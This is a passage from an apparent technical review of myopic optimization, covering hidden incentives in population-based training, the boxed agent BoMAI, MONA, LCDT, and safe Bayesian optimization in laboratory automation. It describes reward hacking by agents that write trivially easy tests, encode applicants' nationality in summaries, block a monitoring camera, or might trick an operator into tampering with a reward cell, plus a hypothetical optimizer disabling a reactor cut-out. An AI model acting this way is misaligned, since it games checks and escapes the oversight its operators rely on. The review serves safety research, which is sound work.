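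Part of the explanation is that a learner that cooperates now has probably been cooperating for a while, so it benefits from its own earlier choices. Take five learners that all cooperate and earn 0, with *T* = 1. If one switches to defecting, it earns ½, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. On the next step the copy earns ½, because the previous move in its own game was cooperation, but the original defector earns −½. One step later both earn −½ while the cooperators earn 0. The outer loop then starts copying cooperators over them, and if nobody else switches, defection dies out.

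An outer loop can also find the later effects by summing reward over more steps. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximized the summed reward over *T* steps, cooperation appeared only for *T* greater than 1.

They found the same pattern in a prediction task, which is closer to what a surrogate model does. A learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean 0, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes the randomness from the first number on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now, but lowers the expected loss on the next step by the variance of the first number. Ordinary training settled on predicting 0 for both, while population-based training often produced learners that gave up accuracy now for an easier task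 later.

### A bandit algorithm in a world with state

Some algorithms can learn to cooperate without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning with a discount rate of 0. Since the agent observes nothing, the algorithm keeps separate running averages of the rewards for cooperating and defecting. With ε = 0.1, this is the epsilon-greedy bandit algorithm. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time.

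The averages are misleading because the agent's choices come in streaks. Most of the rewards it records for cooperating come just after it has cooperated. If it defects during a streak of cooperation, it earns ½, and the average for defecting may overtake the average for cooperating. The agent then switches to defecting, earns −½ on each further defection, and switches back when the average for defecting has fallen far enough. In the runs that failed the test, both averages stayed around −0.07. In the runs that passed, they settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

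The result depends on how the agent is initialized. Krueger and colleagues gave it an artificial memory of having earned −½ by defecting, and set its "previous choice" to cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. Once established, however, cooperation was still present after 50,000 steps.

The same thing could happen to a chemist who never intended to look ahead. Suppose recipe P yields 70% and recipe G yields 65%, but G leaves a coating that raises the yield of the next run by 10 points, whichever recipe comes next. If the chemist runs the two recipes in random order, each recipe follows G half the time, so P averages 75% and G averages 70%. If the chemist alternates blocks of ten runs, G averages 74% and P only 71%. The chemist only compares average yields in both cases, but the comparison shows the benefit of the coating only when the runs are in blocks.

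### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run several learners in an equal number of copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner sacrifices immediate reward, the later benefit goes to whichever learner enters that copy next, so the sacrifice gives the outer loop no basis for selecting that learner.

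Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the basic learners, and Q-learning passed the test in every run. The main exception was the smallest population with the shortest interval (10 learners and *T* = 1), where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. Among recommenders with less than 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so only fairly strong learners exploited the effect.

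Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the service become so different that the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another. This limits the practical use of context swapping, since the copies stay alike only if the learners don't change them much.

### An agent in a sealed room

Some designs deliberately limit an agent's horizon. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), a very capable agent that would have no use for power over the outside world.

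BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards. If the operator goes to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. BoMAI maximizes only the reward of the current episode. Its actions can affect the outside world only after the door opens, when that reward is already fixed. But BoMAI plans ahead within an episode, so it could still seek power inside the room.

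The agent also has to believe that outside events cannot help it, and its past experience doesn't establish whether they can. If BoMAI's reward has always been the number that the operator typed, it has also always been the number in a certain memory cell of the computer. If BoMAI believes that its reward is the number in the cell, it might try to trick the operator into having somebody tamper with the cell after the operator leaves the room. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

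Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make BoMAI favour models of the world that use little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model of only the room should need less memory than one that also covers events outside. If a model needs ℓ cells of memory, its prior probability includes a factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. They call a model benign if, roughly, the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused during the episode. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

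The proof relies on two main assumptions:

- The agent's set of possible models includes the true one. This makes the set so large that no computer could run the algorithm.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. In support, Cohen and colleagues report that among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

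The theorem also does not give a date by which the agent becomes safe. BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this problem by trial and error, because a deceptive answer inside the room would not be catastrophic.

A self-driving laboratory would be harder to seal. Everything that affects the reward before the episode ends has to be inside the box, including the reactor's cut-out. If one episode is a campaign of 100 runs, a boxed agent has the same reason as any other planner to disable the cut-out. Ending the episode after each run would remove that reason, but the agent would then run D until the cut-out tripped.

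### Foresight from an overseer

A method from Google DeepMind tries to keep the benefits of planning without letting the agent discover its own long-term strategies. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine "myopic optimization" with "non-myopic approval". In state *s*, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Using the notion of control incentives from *Agent Incentives*, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control the current state and the two current rewards, but no later states or rewards. An agent with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them.

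The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. The experiments used three settings and gave both methods the same rewards.

- A language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones.
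- A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.
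- In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it saw this happen. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that they could push in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The results depend on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the outcome as the approval. The hints about nationality came back, because they led the fixed model to better-scoring decisions. So the overseer has to judge whether a step looks useful, not how well it turned out.

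MONA doesn't prevent bad actions that pay off within a single step, such as misleading the overseer about the current action. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say it would probably not have found a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. For this reason, they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

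Later work complicates the loan result but supports the main contrast. In April 2025, a follow-up to *MONA* reported that the model could learn to hide hints about nationality even when no monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality, perhaps because of its earlier safety training. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms the difference between the two methods in the grid world. It also replaces the ideal overseer with trained classifiers. Agents with this learned approval did not go back to blocking the camera, but they performed the task poorly.

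### Short-sighted agents that reason about other moments

A sophisticated agent might act on long-term effects even if it cares only about the present. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a March 2021 forum post by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, illustrates this with a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 now and −10 in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it, but Xu and Hubinger give several reasons why it might not.

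One is that the agent may expect its predecessors to have reasoned as it does. If it presses, they probably pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, they probably refrained, and it gets 0. This is close to Krueger and colleagues' informal explanation of why population-based training favours cooperation, except that here the agent does the reasoning itself.

Another reason is that an agent may not know which step it is on. Suppose pressing the button reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that step expects to lose more than it gains by pressing. Similarly, an agent that cannot tell whether it is still in training might behave well in case it is.

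Knowing that an agent is myopic is also not enough to show that it is safe, because any sequence of actions satisfies some short-sighted goal. An agent that cares only about the present could have the goal of not pressing the button. And rewarding a system only for immediate results doesn't ensure that it will reason only about immediate results.

Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a decision theory that ignores such considerations. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, from August 2021, develops one. An LCDT agent works out the effects of its actions as usual, but assumes that they don't affect other agents' decisions or its own later ones. It therefore sees no point in deceiving anyone, or in asking a person to open a door. The method works only if the agent correctly identifies which parts of the world are agents. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, from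 November 2021, Hubinger argues that LCDT shows that the problems can be solved, but he expects the final solution to look different because building in the concept of an agent is unnatural.

One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* thinks the training method matters more. The commenter expects methods like REINFORCE, which reward individual actions, to teach an agent to defect, while selection among whole policies, as in population-based training, could teach it to cooperate. This view fits Krueger and colleagues' results.

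Most of these objections don't apply to a program that calculates expected improvement, because it has no model of its predecessors or of whether it is still in training. But people do select among whole programs when they tune an optimizer.

### Tuning an optimizer across campaigns

Suppose a laboratory uses an optimizer that considers only the next run, but tries different settings for it over many campaigns and keeps those with the highest total yield. The optimizer is still short-sighted, but the tuning takes the whole campaign into account, as did the bandit algorithm that chose among programs for a whole campaign. The tuning will favour a temperature limit that rules out D, for a total of 7,100, unless some version of the start-up script disables the cut-out and brings the total to 7,326.

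A difference of 226 points is easy to detect. If the yields of single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the total of 100 runs has a standard deviation of only about 30, so one campaign with each version would normally be enough.

Judging each version by its last run alone would not solve the problem. An optimizer that always runs D has a 0.6% chance of reaching run 100 with the cut-out working, so in nearly every campaign it would have no yield on that run and the laboratory would discard it. Population-based training favoured cooperation for a similar reason when it evaluated a single step.

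Much depends on what the tuning can change. Krueger and colleagues point out that population-based training has more control than most outer loops because it copies everything a learner has learned, many times during training. Ordinary tuning adjusts only a few settings between runs. If it can change only how strongly the optimizer favours uncertain recipes, it cannot make the optimizer disable a cut-out.

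The laboratory could try context swapping by moving the versions to different reactors after every run. A version that disabled a cut-out would lose a run's yield, and the others would share the benefit. But the others would also share the benefit when a version avoided D, so the tuning would stop favouring caution too. The method also requires the reactors to stay similar, which becomes less likely as their histories diverge.

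Approval in the style of MONA would be more selective. A chemist could add 4 points to A's score for sparing the cut-out, and add no points for disabling it. A would then score 75 against D's 74, and the optimizer would run A without planning ahead. The chemist should not replace this judgement with a model trained on the later yields of past campaigns, because such a model could learn that campaigns with a disabled cut-out produced more, and would then approve of disabling it.

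A laboratory might also train a neural network to choose experiments by running it through thousands of simulated campaigns. If the training rewards total yield, the network can learn to protect its campaigns, but only by means that exist in the simulator. Farquhar and colleagues make the general point that training in a simulator gives an agent no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. The network would therefore not learn to disable the reactor's cut-out if the simulator included no way to disable it.

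Learning across campaigns doesn't require retraining. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3, an early large language model, became better at new two-armed bandit problems after seeing others in the same prompt. It started out worse than two standard algorithms, and improved partly because its expectations about payoffs came to match the problems it had seen. The arms in that experiment had no lasting effects to discover. But the records of past campaigns with the reactor would show that campaigns with many runs of D tended to end early.

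## Knowledge as something every experiment changes

In most of the calculations so far, the software already had the average yields. A real optimizer has to learn them, and each run changes the information it has, even if the run leaves the reactor unchanged. So a bandit problem is still sequential in one respect, because the first result affects which recipe is worth trying second.

### The belief state

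In Bayesian optimization, the surrogate holds the optimizer's belief state, *b*. Before a run, the optimizer treats the result as a random draw from the surrogate's prediction. After the run, it uses Bayes' rule to update *b* to a new belief state, *b*′.

This process is an MDP. *EARL-BO* (Cheon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order of the data doesn't matter, so the set of results so far can serve as the state. The actions are the possible experiments, and the surrogate supplies the transition probabilities. For AI systems that also propose hypotheses, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) defines a wider "inquiry state", which adds background knowledge and the current hypotheses to the data and beliefs.

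In the five-recipe reactor with known yields, all states had the same POWER because each action had the same effect in every state. Belief states don't meet this condition, because the first trial of a recipe may change the optimizer's beliefs a great deal, while the hundredth will hardly change them.

Suppose that *n* runs remain, all equally costly, and that the objective is total yield. Write *V*ₙ(*b*) for the highest total the optimizer can expect from belief state *b*, and *m*(*a*) for the yield it expects from recipe *a*. Then

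*V*ₙ(*b*) = max over *a* of { *m*(*a*) + E[*V*ₙ₋₁(*b*′)] }, with *V*₀ = 0.

This is a Bellman recursion, which works out the value of a long plan from the values of shorter ones. The first term is the run's expected yield, and the second is the total yield expected from later runs, once the optimizer has this run's result. Kharkovskii, Ling and Low (2020) use equations of this form in *Nonmyopic Gaussian Process Optimization with Macro-Actions*. They note that if the plan covers every remaining run, the right balance between exploring and exploiting follows from the recursion, so the designer doesn't need to add a bonus for uncertainty.

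### One run or two

Suppose a laboratory has two recipes and its results have no noise. The known recipe always yields 50%. The untried one yields 90% with probability 0.4 and otherwise 20%.

With one run left, the known recipe is better. The untried one has an expected yield of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. With two runs left, these are the sensible plans:

| First run | Second run | Expected total |
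|---|---|---|
| Known recipe | Known recipe | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| Known recipe | Untried recipe | 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98 |
| Untried recipe | Whichever has turned out better | 0.48 + 0.66 = 1.14 |

Repeating the new recipe if it yields 0.9 and going back to the known one if it doesn't gives the second run an expected yield of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. Without the first result, the best expected yield for the second run would be 0.50. The difference of 0.16 is the value of information, and getting it lowers the first run's expected yield by only 0.02. Over 100 runs, trying the new recipe first raises the expected total from 50 to about 65.8.

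When the agent knew the averages, the best arm was the same at every discount rate, but now it depends on the rate. If the second run counts γ times as much as the first, trying the new recipe is better when 0.16γ exceeds 0.02, which means γ is above 1/8. The same calculation applies if γ is the probability that the laboratory will still be running tomorrow. An optimizer that expects to be switched off therefore has less reason to learn, though in this laboratory its actions can't affect whether it is switched off.

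### Expected improvement as the one-step case

Many experimenters care about the best recipe found by the end of a campaign, not the total yield along the way. The reward for a run is then its improvement on the best result so far. *Differentiating Policies for Non-Myopic Bayesian Optimization* (Nwankwo and Bindel, 2024) shows that these rewards sum to the overall gain. For example, if the best yield rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.9, the improvements are 0.1 and 0.3, which sum to 0.4.

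Jiang, Karrer and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees*, write the recursion for this objective as

*v*ₙ(*x* | *D*) = *v*₁(*x* | *D*) + E[max over *x*′ of *v*ₙ₋₁(*x*′ | *D*′)],

where *D* is the data so far and *D*′ is the same data plus the result at *x*. With one run left, only *v*₁ remains, and *v*₁ is expected improvement.

For the two recipes above, expected improvement is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16 for the untried recipe and 0 for the known one. An optimizer that maximizes expected improvement therefore picks the untried recipe even for the last run, which an optimizer maximizing total yield would not do. The 0.16 equals the value of information because both measure how much better the best available recipe will be afterwards. Expected improvement therefore already includes the benefit of using a good recipe later, but not the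 benefit of a result that guides later experiments.

This matters when an experiment is informative but cannot set a record. Suppose the best yield so far is 0.5 and two runs remain. One of four new recipes yields 0.9 and the other three yield 0.3, but which one is good is unknown. A fifth recipe, used for scouting, yields 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 depending on which of the four is the good one. Expected improvement is 0 for the scouting recipe and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 for each new recipe, so an optimizer that maximizes it never scouts. Trying two new recipes gives a 50% chance of finding the good one, for an average improvement of 0.20. An optimizer that plans two runs ahead would scout first and then run the good recipe, for a certain improvement of 0.40.

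*Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) describes the same contrast in a related problem, where a system chooses which measurements to take before it makes a prediction, much as a doctor orders tests. If each measurement contributes separately to the prediction, choosing one step at a time can be close to optimal. Planning ahead helps when a measurement is valuable because it makes later ones worthwhile.

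### What looking further ahead gains

The surrogate models used in practice allow a continuous range of results, each leading to a different belief state, so nobody can solve the recursion exactly for a campaign of any substantial length. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) says that one-step rules are widely used because they take little compute, and that even two-step lookahead is often intractable. It says lookahead is likely to be most useful when the laboratory can run very few experiments.

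One approximation is rollout. For each candidate experiment, the program draws a simulated result from the surrogate, continues the simulation for a few steps with a simple rule such as expected improvement, and averages the outcome over many repetitions. Yue and Al Kontar (2020) prove in *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?* that rollout does at least as well on average as the simple rule it builds on, provided that recalculating partway through never makes that rule worse. The proof assumes that the surrogate is correct. If the surrogate is wrong, every extra simulated step adds error, so Yue and Al Kontar choose how many steps to look ahead by comparing the expected benefit with a bound on the surrogate's error.

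Jiang and colleagues plan experiments with a tree of possible results. In their four-step version, the tree branches into 10 possible results of the first experiment, 5 of each second experiment and 3 of each third. That makes 1 + 10 + 50 + 150 = 211 hypothetical experiments, which the program optimizes together. They tested the method on nine artificial functions that earlier researchers had chosen for being hard to optimize, with 100 repetitions of each. The score is the fraction of the gap between the best starting value and the true optimum that the search closes.

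| Rule | Average score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 0.576 | 1.2 |
| Two steps | 0.725 | 7.2 |
| Three steps | 0.747 | 39.5 |
| Four steps | 0.753 | 197.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the second step, but the gain varies a lot between functions. Two-step lookahead raised the score from 0.349 to 0.827 on one function and lowered it from 0.627 to 0.478 on another. An older two-step method averaged 0.524, which is worse than expected improvement, and took more than half an hour per decision. Jiang and colleagues don't know why the gains level off. The larger trees may be too hard to optimize, or longer plans may depend too much on the surrogate being right.

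Cheon and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent inside the surrogate to plan three experiments ahead. With only two variables to adjust, the agent did little better than expected improvement. Its advantage was clearer with five and eight variables on the more complicated test functions, and larger still with 30. With eight variables, planning five experiments ahead was no better than planning three ahead. They suspect what they call "planning delusion", in which the agent plans carefully for a function that exists only in its model.

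The most recent results on planning ahead are mixed. *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) gave the optimizer the correct statistical model of a function on a three-dimensional grid. Two-step lookahead reduced the average number of experiments per search from about 76.4 to 72.9, or less than 5%. In the problem of choosing measurements, *BRiG-AFA* (2026) reports that planning ahead raised accuracy from 64.1% to 69.0% on an artificial task when the system could take two measurements. With eight measurements, the gain was under one percentage point. On real images of clothing, where the system could look at four pixels, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 49.8%.

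Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization*, tested two-step rules on a noisy function with many local optima, in five and ten dimensions. In the version of October 2026, these rules did no better over 100 evaluations than their one-step counterparts. Zhang and Chen's own method trains a neural network on simulated campaigns, with each choice labelled by the improvement still to come. After 500 evaluations in ten dimensions, it had reached −3.1, where 0 is the optimum, while a form of expected improvement was stuck at −18.5. But when the simulations covered the whole search space instead of its promising parts, the network reached only −15.1, so the long horizon doesn't explain all of the gain. When experiments have a cost, lookahead can also gain less than predicted. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) found only part of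 the gain its model predicted when it used recorded data.

All of these methods plan ahead by predicting only how the optimizer's knowledge will change. Their surrogates assume that experiments do not change the response *f*. Like a simulator that omits the cut-out, such a model gives the program no way to discover that disabling the cut-out would prolong the campaign.

### Is information a kind of power?

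The third premise of the bandit argument, that no choice of recipe puts the optimizer in a better position for the remaining runs, is false as stated for an optimizer that is still learning. Trying the new recipe raises the expected yield of the best next run from 0.50 to 0.66.

Nor does this depend on yield being the objective. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the recipes, and let *r*(*a*, θ) be the reward from recipe *a* under any objective. Then

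E[max over *a* of *r*(*a*, θ)] ≥ max over *a* of E[*r*(*a*, θ)].

The left side is the highest expected value the optimizer can achieve if it learns θ before choosing, and the right side is the highest it can achieve if it doesn't. The left side can't be smaller, because an optimizer that has learned θ can still make the same choice it would have made without learning it. The two sides are equal when nothing the optimizer could learn would change its choice.

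To see how often information helps, suppose the known recipe makes product Z, while the untried one makes X with probability 0.4 and Y with probability 0.6. The rewards for the three products are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Knowing whether the new recipe makes X or Y changes the best choice only if Z's reward lies between the other two, which happens in a third of the draws. The information is worth nothing in the other two thirds, and it never does harm.

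Information therefore fits Bostrom's description of a convergent means reasonably well, and his list includes the closely related aim of better reasoning. In their appendix on agents unfamiliar with their environment, Turner and colleagues also count learning as a gain in POWER.

But the trial run opens no experiment and closes none. The same two recipes are available before and after it, and what the optimizer gains is a better choice between them. We can compare this with the permanent liners by treating the belief as part of the state. An optimizer that knows which product the new recipe makes can always have the better of two products, so its POWER is ⅔. One that doesn't know can find out on its next run, at the cost of one run with an average reward of ½. Its POWER is therefore at least

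(1 − γ) · ½ + γ · ⅔,

which is within (1 − γ)/6 of the informed optimizer's. At γ = 0.99 the gap is less than 0.002. Patience did not close the gap between the permanent liners, but here the agent can always get the information later.

Calling this power-seeking in the sense that worries people would be misleading, because every informative experiment would count, including those that chemists perform by hand. An optimizer that knows more about its recipes is no harder to switch off, and removing a recipe from its list works as well as before. Information about something else, such as the operators' plans for shutting the system down, would be more concerning, but an optimizer that can only choose from a list of recipes has no way to seek it. The third premise still needs to be reworded as "no choice of recipe changes which experiments the optimizer can run later".

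### Experiments that unlock other experiments

Even the reworded premise is false in some laboratories. In safe Bayesian optimization, the software may run an experiment only if it has good evidence that the experiment is safe, and much of that evidence comes from its own earlier runs. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, describes the usual cycle, in which the algorithm works out which settings are safe, runs the best candidate among them, and works out the safe settings again. Somebody has to supply a few safe settings at the start.

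Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced the best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). Medical treatment was one of the motivating cases. A doctor looking for the best pattern of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury can start with patterns known to be tolerable and move gradually to similar ones. In the original version, the quantity being maximized must itself never fall below a threshold. Later versions, such as the one in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), use a separate surrogate for each safety measurement.

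Take a reactor whose only setting is its temperature *x*. Let *g*(*x*) be the pressure margin, the difference between the pressure the vessel can withstand and the pressure it reaches. The operators require a margin of at least *h* = 1 bar. They also supply a limit *L* on how fast the margin can change with temperature, say 0.1 bar per degree, and a starting set *S* of safe temperatures. Each round then has six steps:

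1. Bound. For each temperature, the surrogate gives an interval that very probably contains the true margin, from a lower end ℓ(*x*) to an upper end *u*(*x*). The algorithm keeps only the overlap with earlier intervals, so they never widen.
2. Certify. A temperature *x*′ joins *S* if some *x* already in *S* satisfies ℓ(*x*) − *L* · |*x* − *x*′| ≥ *h*. Even in the worst case, the margin cannot fall below 1 bar between *x* and *x*′.
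3. Find the expanders. These are the temperatures in *S* that might enlarge it. The test is the same, but with the optimistic value *u*(*x*) in place of ℓ(*x*) and an *x*′ that is still outside *S*.
4. Find the possible maximizers. These are the temperatures in *S* that could still turn out to give the best yield, judging by the intervals for yield.
5. Run. Among all expanders and possible maximizers, the algorithm picks the one with the widest interval.
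6. Update. The new measurements go into the surrogates.

Suppose that after a run at 110 °C, the interval for the margin there is 2.2 to 3.4 bar. The lower end is 1.2 bar above the threshold, which certifies temperatures up to 12 degrees away, so 120 °C joins the safe set. The upper end would certify temperatures up to 24 degrees away, including 130 °C, so 110 °C is still an expander.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can set, every run is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a setting within ε of the best reachable one. The reachable settings are the initial safe set, plus every setting that could be certified as safe after measuring that set to within ε, plus any that could be certified after measuring the enlarged set in the same way, and so on until no more can be added. If the margin falls below 1 bar between 160 and 180 °C and then recovers, SafeOpt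 will never run the reactor at 200 °C, even if that temperature is safe and gives the best yield.

The guarantee also depends on *L* and on intervals wide enough to contain the true values. The width in the original theorem includes a constant of 300, and Sui and colleagues acknowledge that overly cautious intervals slow the algorithm considerably. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a variant, SafeOpt-MC, that certifies a setting when the lower end of that setting's own interval is above the threshold. Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors, an inverted pendulum and a walking robot.

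### Giving up yield for a larger choice

Expanding the safe set can lower yield at first, and the gain may take several runs to appear. Suppose the safe set allows the reactor to run at 100, 110 or 120 °C. The optimizer predicts with near certainty that the yield is 55% at 110 °C and 52% at 120 °C, and no other safe setting is better. A run at 120 °C would certify 130 °C as safe, where the yield is 70% with probability 0.3 and otherwise 40%.

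Running at 120 °C yields 3 points less than running at 110 °C. The first run at 130 °C has an expected yield of 49%, which is 6 points less than at 110 °C. After that, the optimizer can stay at 130 °C if the yield there is 70% and return to 110 °C if it isn't. Each remaining run then has an expected yield of 59.5%, a gain of 4.5 points over 110 °C. Over four runs, the plan has the same expected total as staying at 110 °C. Over five, it raises the expected total from 275 to 279.5.

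Expected improvement, restricted to certified temperatures, would never choose this plan, because its score for 120 °C is almost zero and 130 °C isn't certified. SafeOpt may well carry out the expansion because its rule is to run expanders, but it doesn't calculate that five runs are enough and four are too few. The rule is short-sighted in form, since it uses only the current uncertainty at each setting, yet following it gives up immediate yield for a larger set of options.

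StageOpt, introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), makes this clearer by dividing a campaign of fixed length into two stages, one for each aim. In the first stage, the algorithm runs only expanders, choosing the one whose safety measurements are most uncertain. The second stage starts after a set number of runs, or sooner if the uncertainty about all expanders has fallen below a tolerance. The algorithm then optimizes the objective within the safe set it has built up, using any standard method.

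One practical reason for this design is that SafeOpt has to compare the widths of intervals for different quantities, such as temperature and gripping force. Another is that a clinical trial may find it easier to ask patients only about comfort at first and measure the benefit of a treatment later. In tests with spinal cord stimulation, StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better stimulation pattern.

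StageOpt doesn't use the objective to choose experiments in its first stage. If one chemist wants yield and another wants purity, the algorithm runs the same expansion experiments for both, provided the pressure readings are the same. This is instrumental convergence by design, because a programmer decided in advance that a larger safe set would be useful for any goal a user might have. Bostrom's thesis instead concerns agents that have different goals and reason their way to the same means.

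### Option-seeking in the formal sense

Sui and colleagues say they restrict themselves to the "bandit setting, where decisions do not cause state transitions". This is true of the reactor itself, which could physically have run at 130 °C from the beginning and is not changed by a run at 120 °C. But a bandit has the same arms in every round, whereas under SafeOpt's rule the available arms depend on earlier choices. The state therefore has to include the safe set, and the second premise of the bandit argument fails.

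The calculation with POWER confirms this. Suppose the agent knows the yields, and one run at 120 °C certifies 130 °C. With four temperatures available, POWER under uniform rewards is 4/5. With three, the agent can run once at 120 °C and then have all four, so its POWER is at least (1 − γ)/2 + 4γ/5, or 0.77 when γ = 0.9. A run at 120 °C leads to a state with more POWER than a run at 110 °C does, so choosing it counts as POWER-seeking under Turner and colleagues' definition. The difference is at most 0.03, because an agent that runs at 110 °C first can still certify 130 °C later.

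An optimal agent would often not expand the safe set. As γ approaches 1, an agent that knows the yields goes to 130 °C only if that is the best of the four temperatures, which happens in a quarter of the draws. In another quarter, 120 °C is best and the agent certifies 130 °C without needing it. In the remaining half, it settles at 100 or 110 °C and leaves the safe set unchanged. SafeOpt doesn't know the yields and keeps testing expanders until it has certified nearly everything it can reach, so it seeks options more persistently than most of the optimal agents that the theorems describe.

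The options that SafeOpt gains are temperatures that meet the operators' own safety requirement, and the operators want it to find them. The danger lies in other ways of enlarging the set. If *L* were 0.05 instead of 0.1, SafeOpt could use the 1.2 bar at 110 °C to certify temperatures up to 24 degrees away, and 130 °C would become available without another run. A pressure gauge that understated the pressure would have a similar effect. SafeOpt can't change *L* or the gauge, because it takes both *L* and the readings as inputs. But if a laboratory tunes its software across campaigns and includes *L* among the settings it adjusts for total yield, *L* could be changed that way. Until an accident lowers the yield, the tuning will tend to favour smaller values, because they make more temperatures available sooner. The laboratory should therefore set *L* from chemical knowledge and keep it out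 of the tuning.

SafeOpt also relies on every run starting afresh. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) deals with agents whose actions change their state. Before it adds a state to the safe set, it checks that the agent can reach that state safely and return to states already known to be safe. SafeOpt doesn't need these checks as long as the reactor cleans itself completely. If a hot run left a deposit that raised the pressure of the next one, a temperature that was safe in a clean vessel might be unsafe in a dirty one, and the certificate for 120 °C would have to specify which runs had come before.

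## Budgets, materials and equipment: when a laboratory loop carries physical state

A deposit in the reactor is one of several things that can carry over from one experiment to the next. Runs also use up reagents and money, leave pumps and heaters at their last settings, alter the sample used in the next step, and wear out equipment. All of these belong in the state, and an optimizer that affects them no longer faces a bandit problem. The optimizer may gain a negligible amount by managing them, or more than it could gain from any better recipe.

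### A catalyst that runs out

Suppose the reactor has six units of catalyst and can run two recipes. The strong recipe uses three units and yields 1.0 gram of product. The weak recipe uses one unit and yields 0.6 grams. An optimizer that maximizes only the next run's yield picks the strong recipe both times and produces 2.0 grams before the catalyst runs out. Six runs of the weak recipe would produce 3.6 grams from the same amount of catalyst.

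The state consists of the catalyst left and the number of runs left. Saving catalyst makes sense only if there is time to use it:

| Runs left, with six units | Best plan | Total (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong | 1.0 |
| 2 | Strong twice | 2.0 |
| 3 | Strong once, weak twice | 2.2 |
| 4 | Strong once, weak three times | 2.8 |
| 5 | Weak five times | 3.0 |
| 6 or more | Weak six times | 3.6 |

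*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) studies the general problem, in which each pull of an arm brings a random reward and uses random amounts of several resources. The process stops when the total use of any resource exceeds its budget. Even an agent that knows every arm's average reward and resource use can't simply play the best arm, because the right choice depends on what is left. Suppose there are *d* arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of its own resource, and there are *B* units of each resource. Playing only one arm yields a total reward of *B*, while playing the arms in turn yields *dB*.

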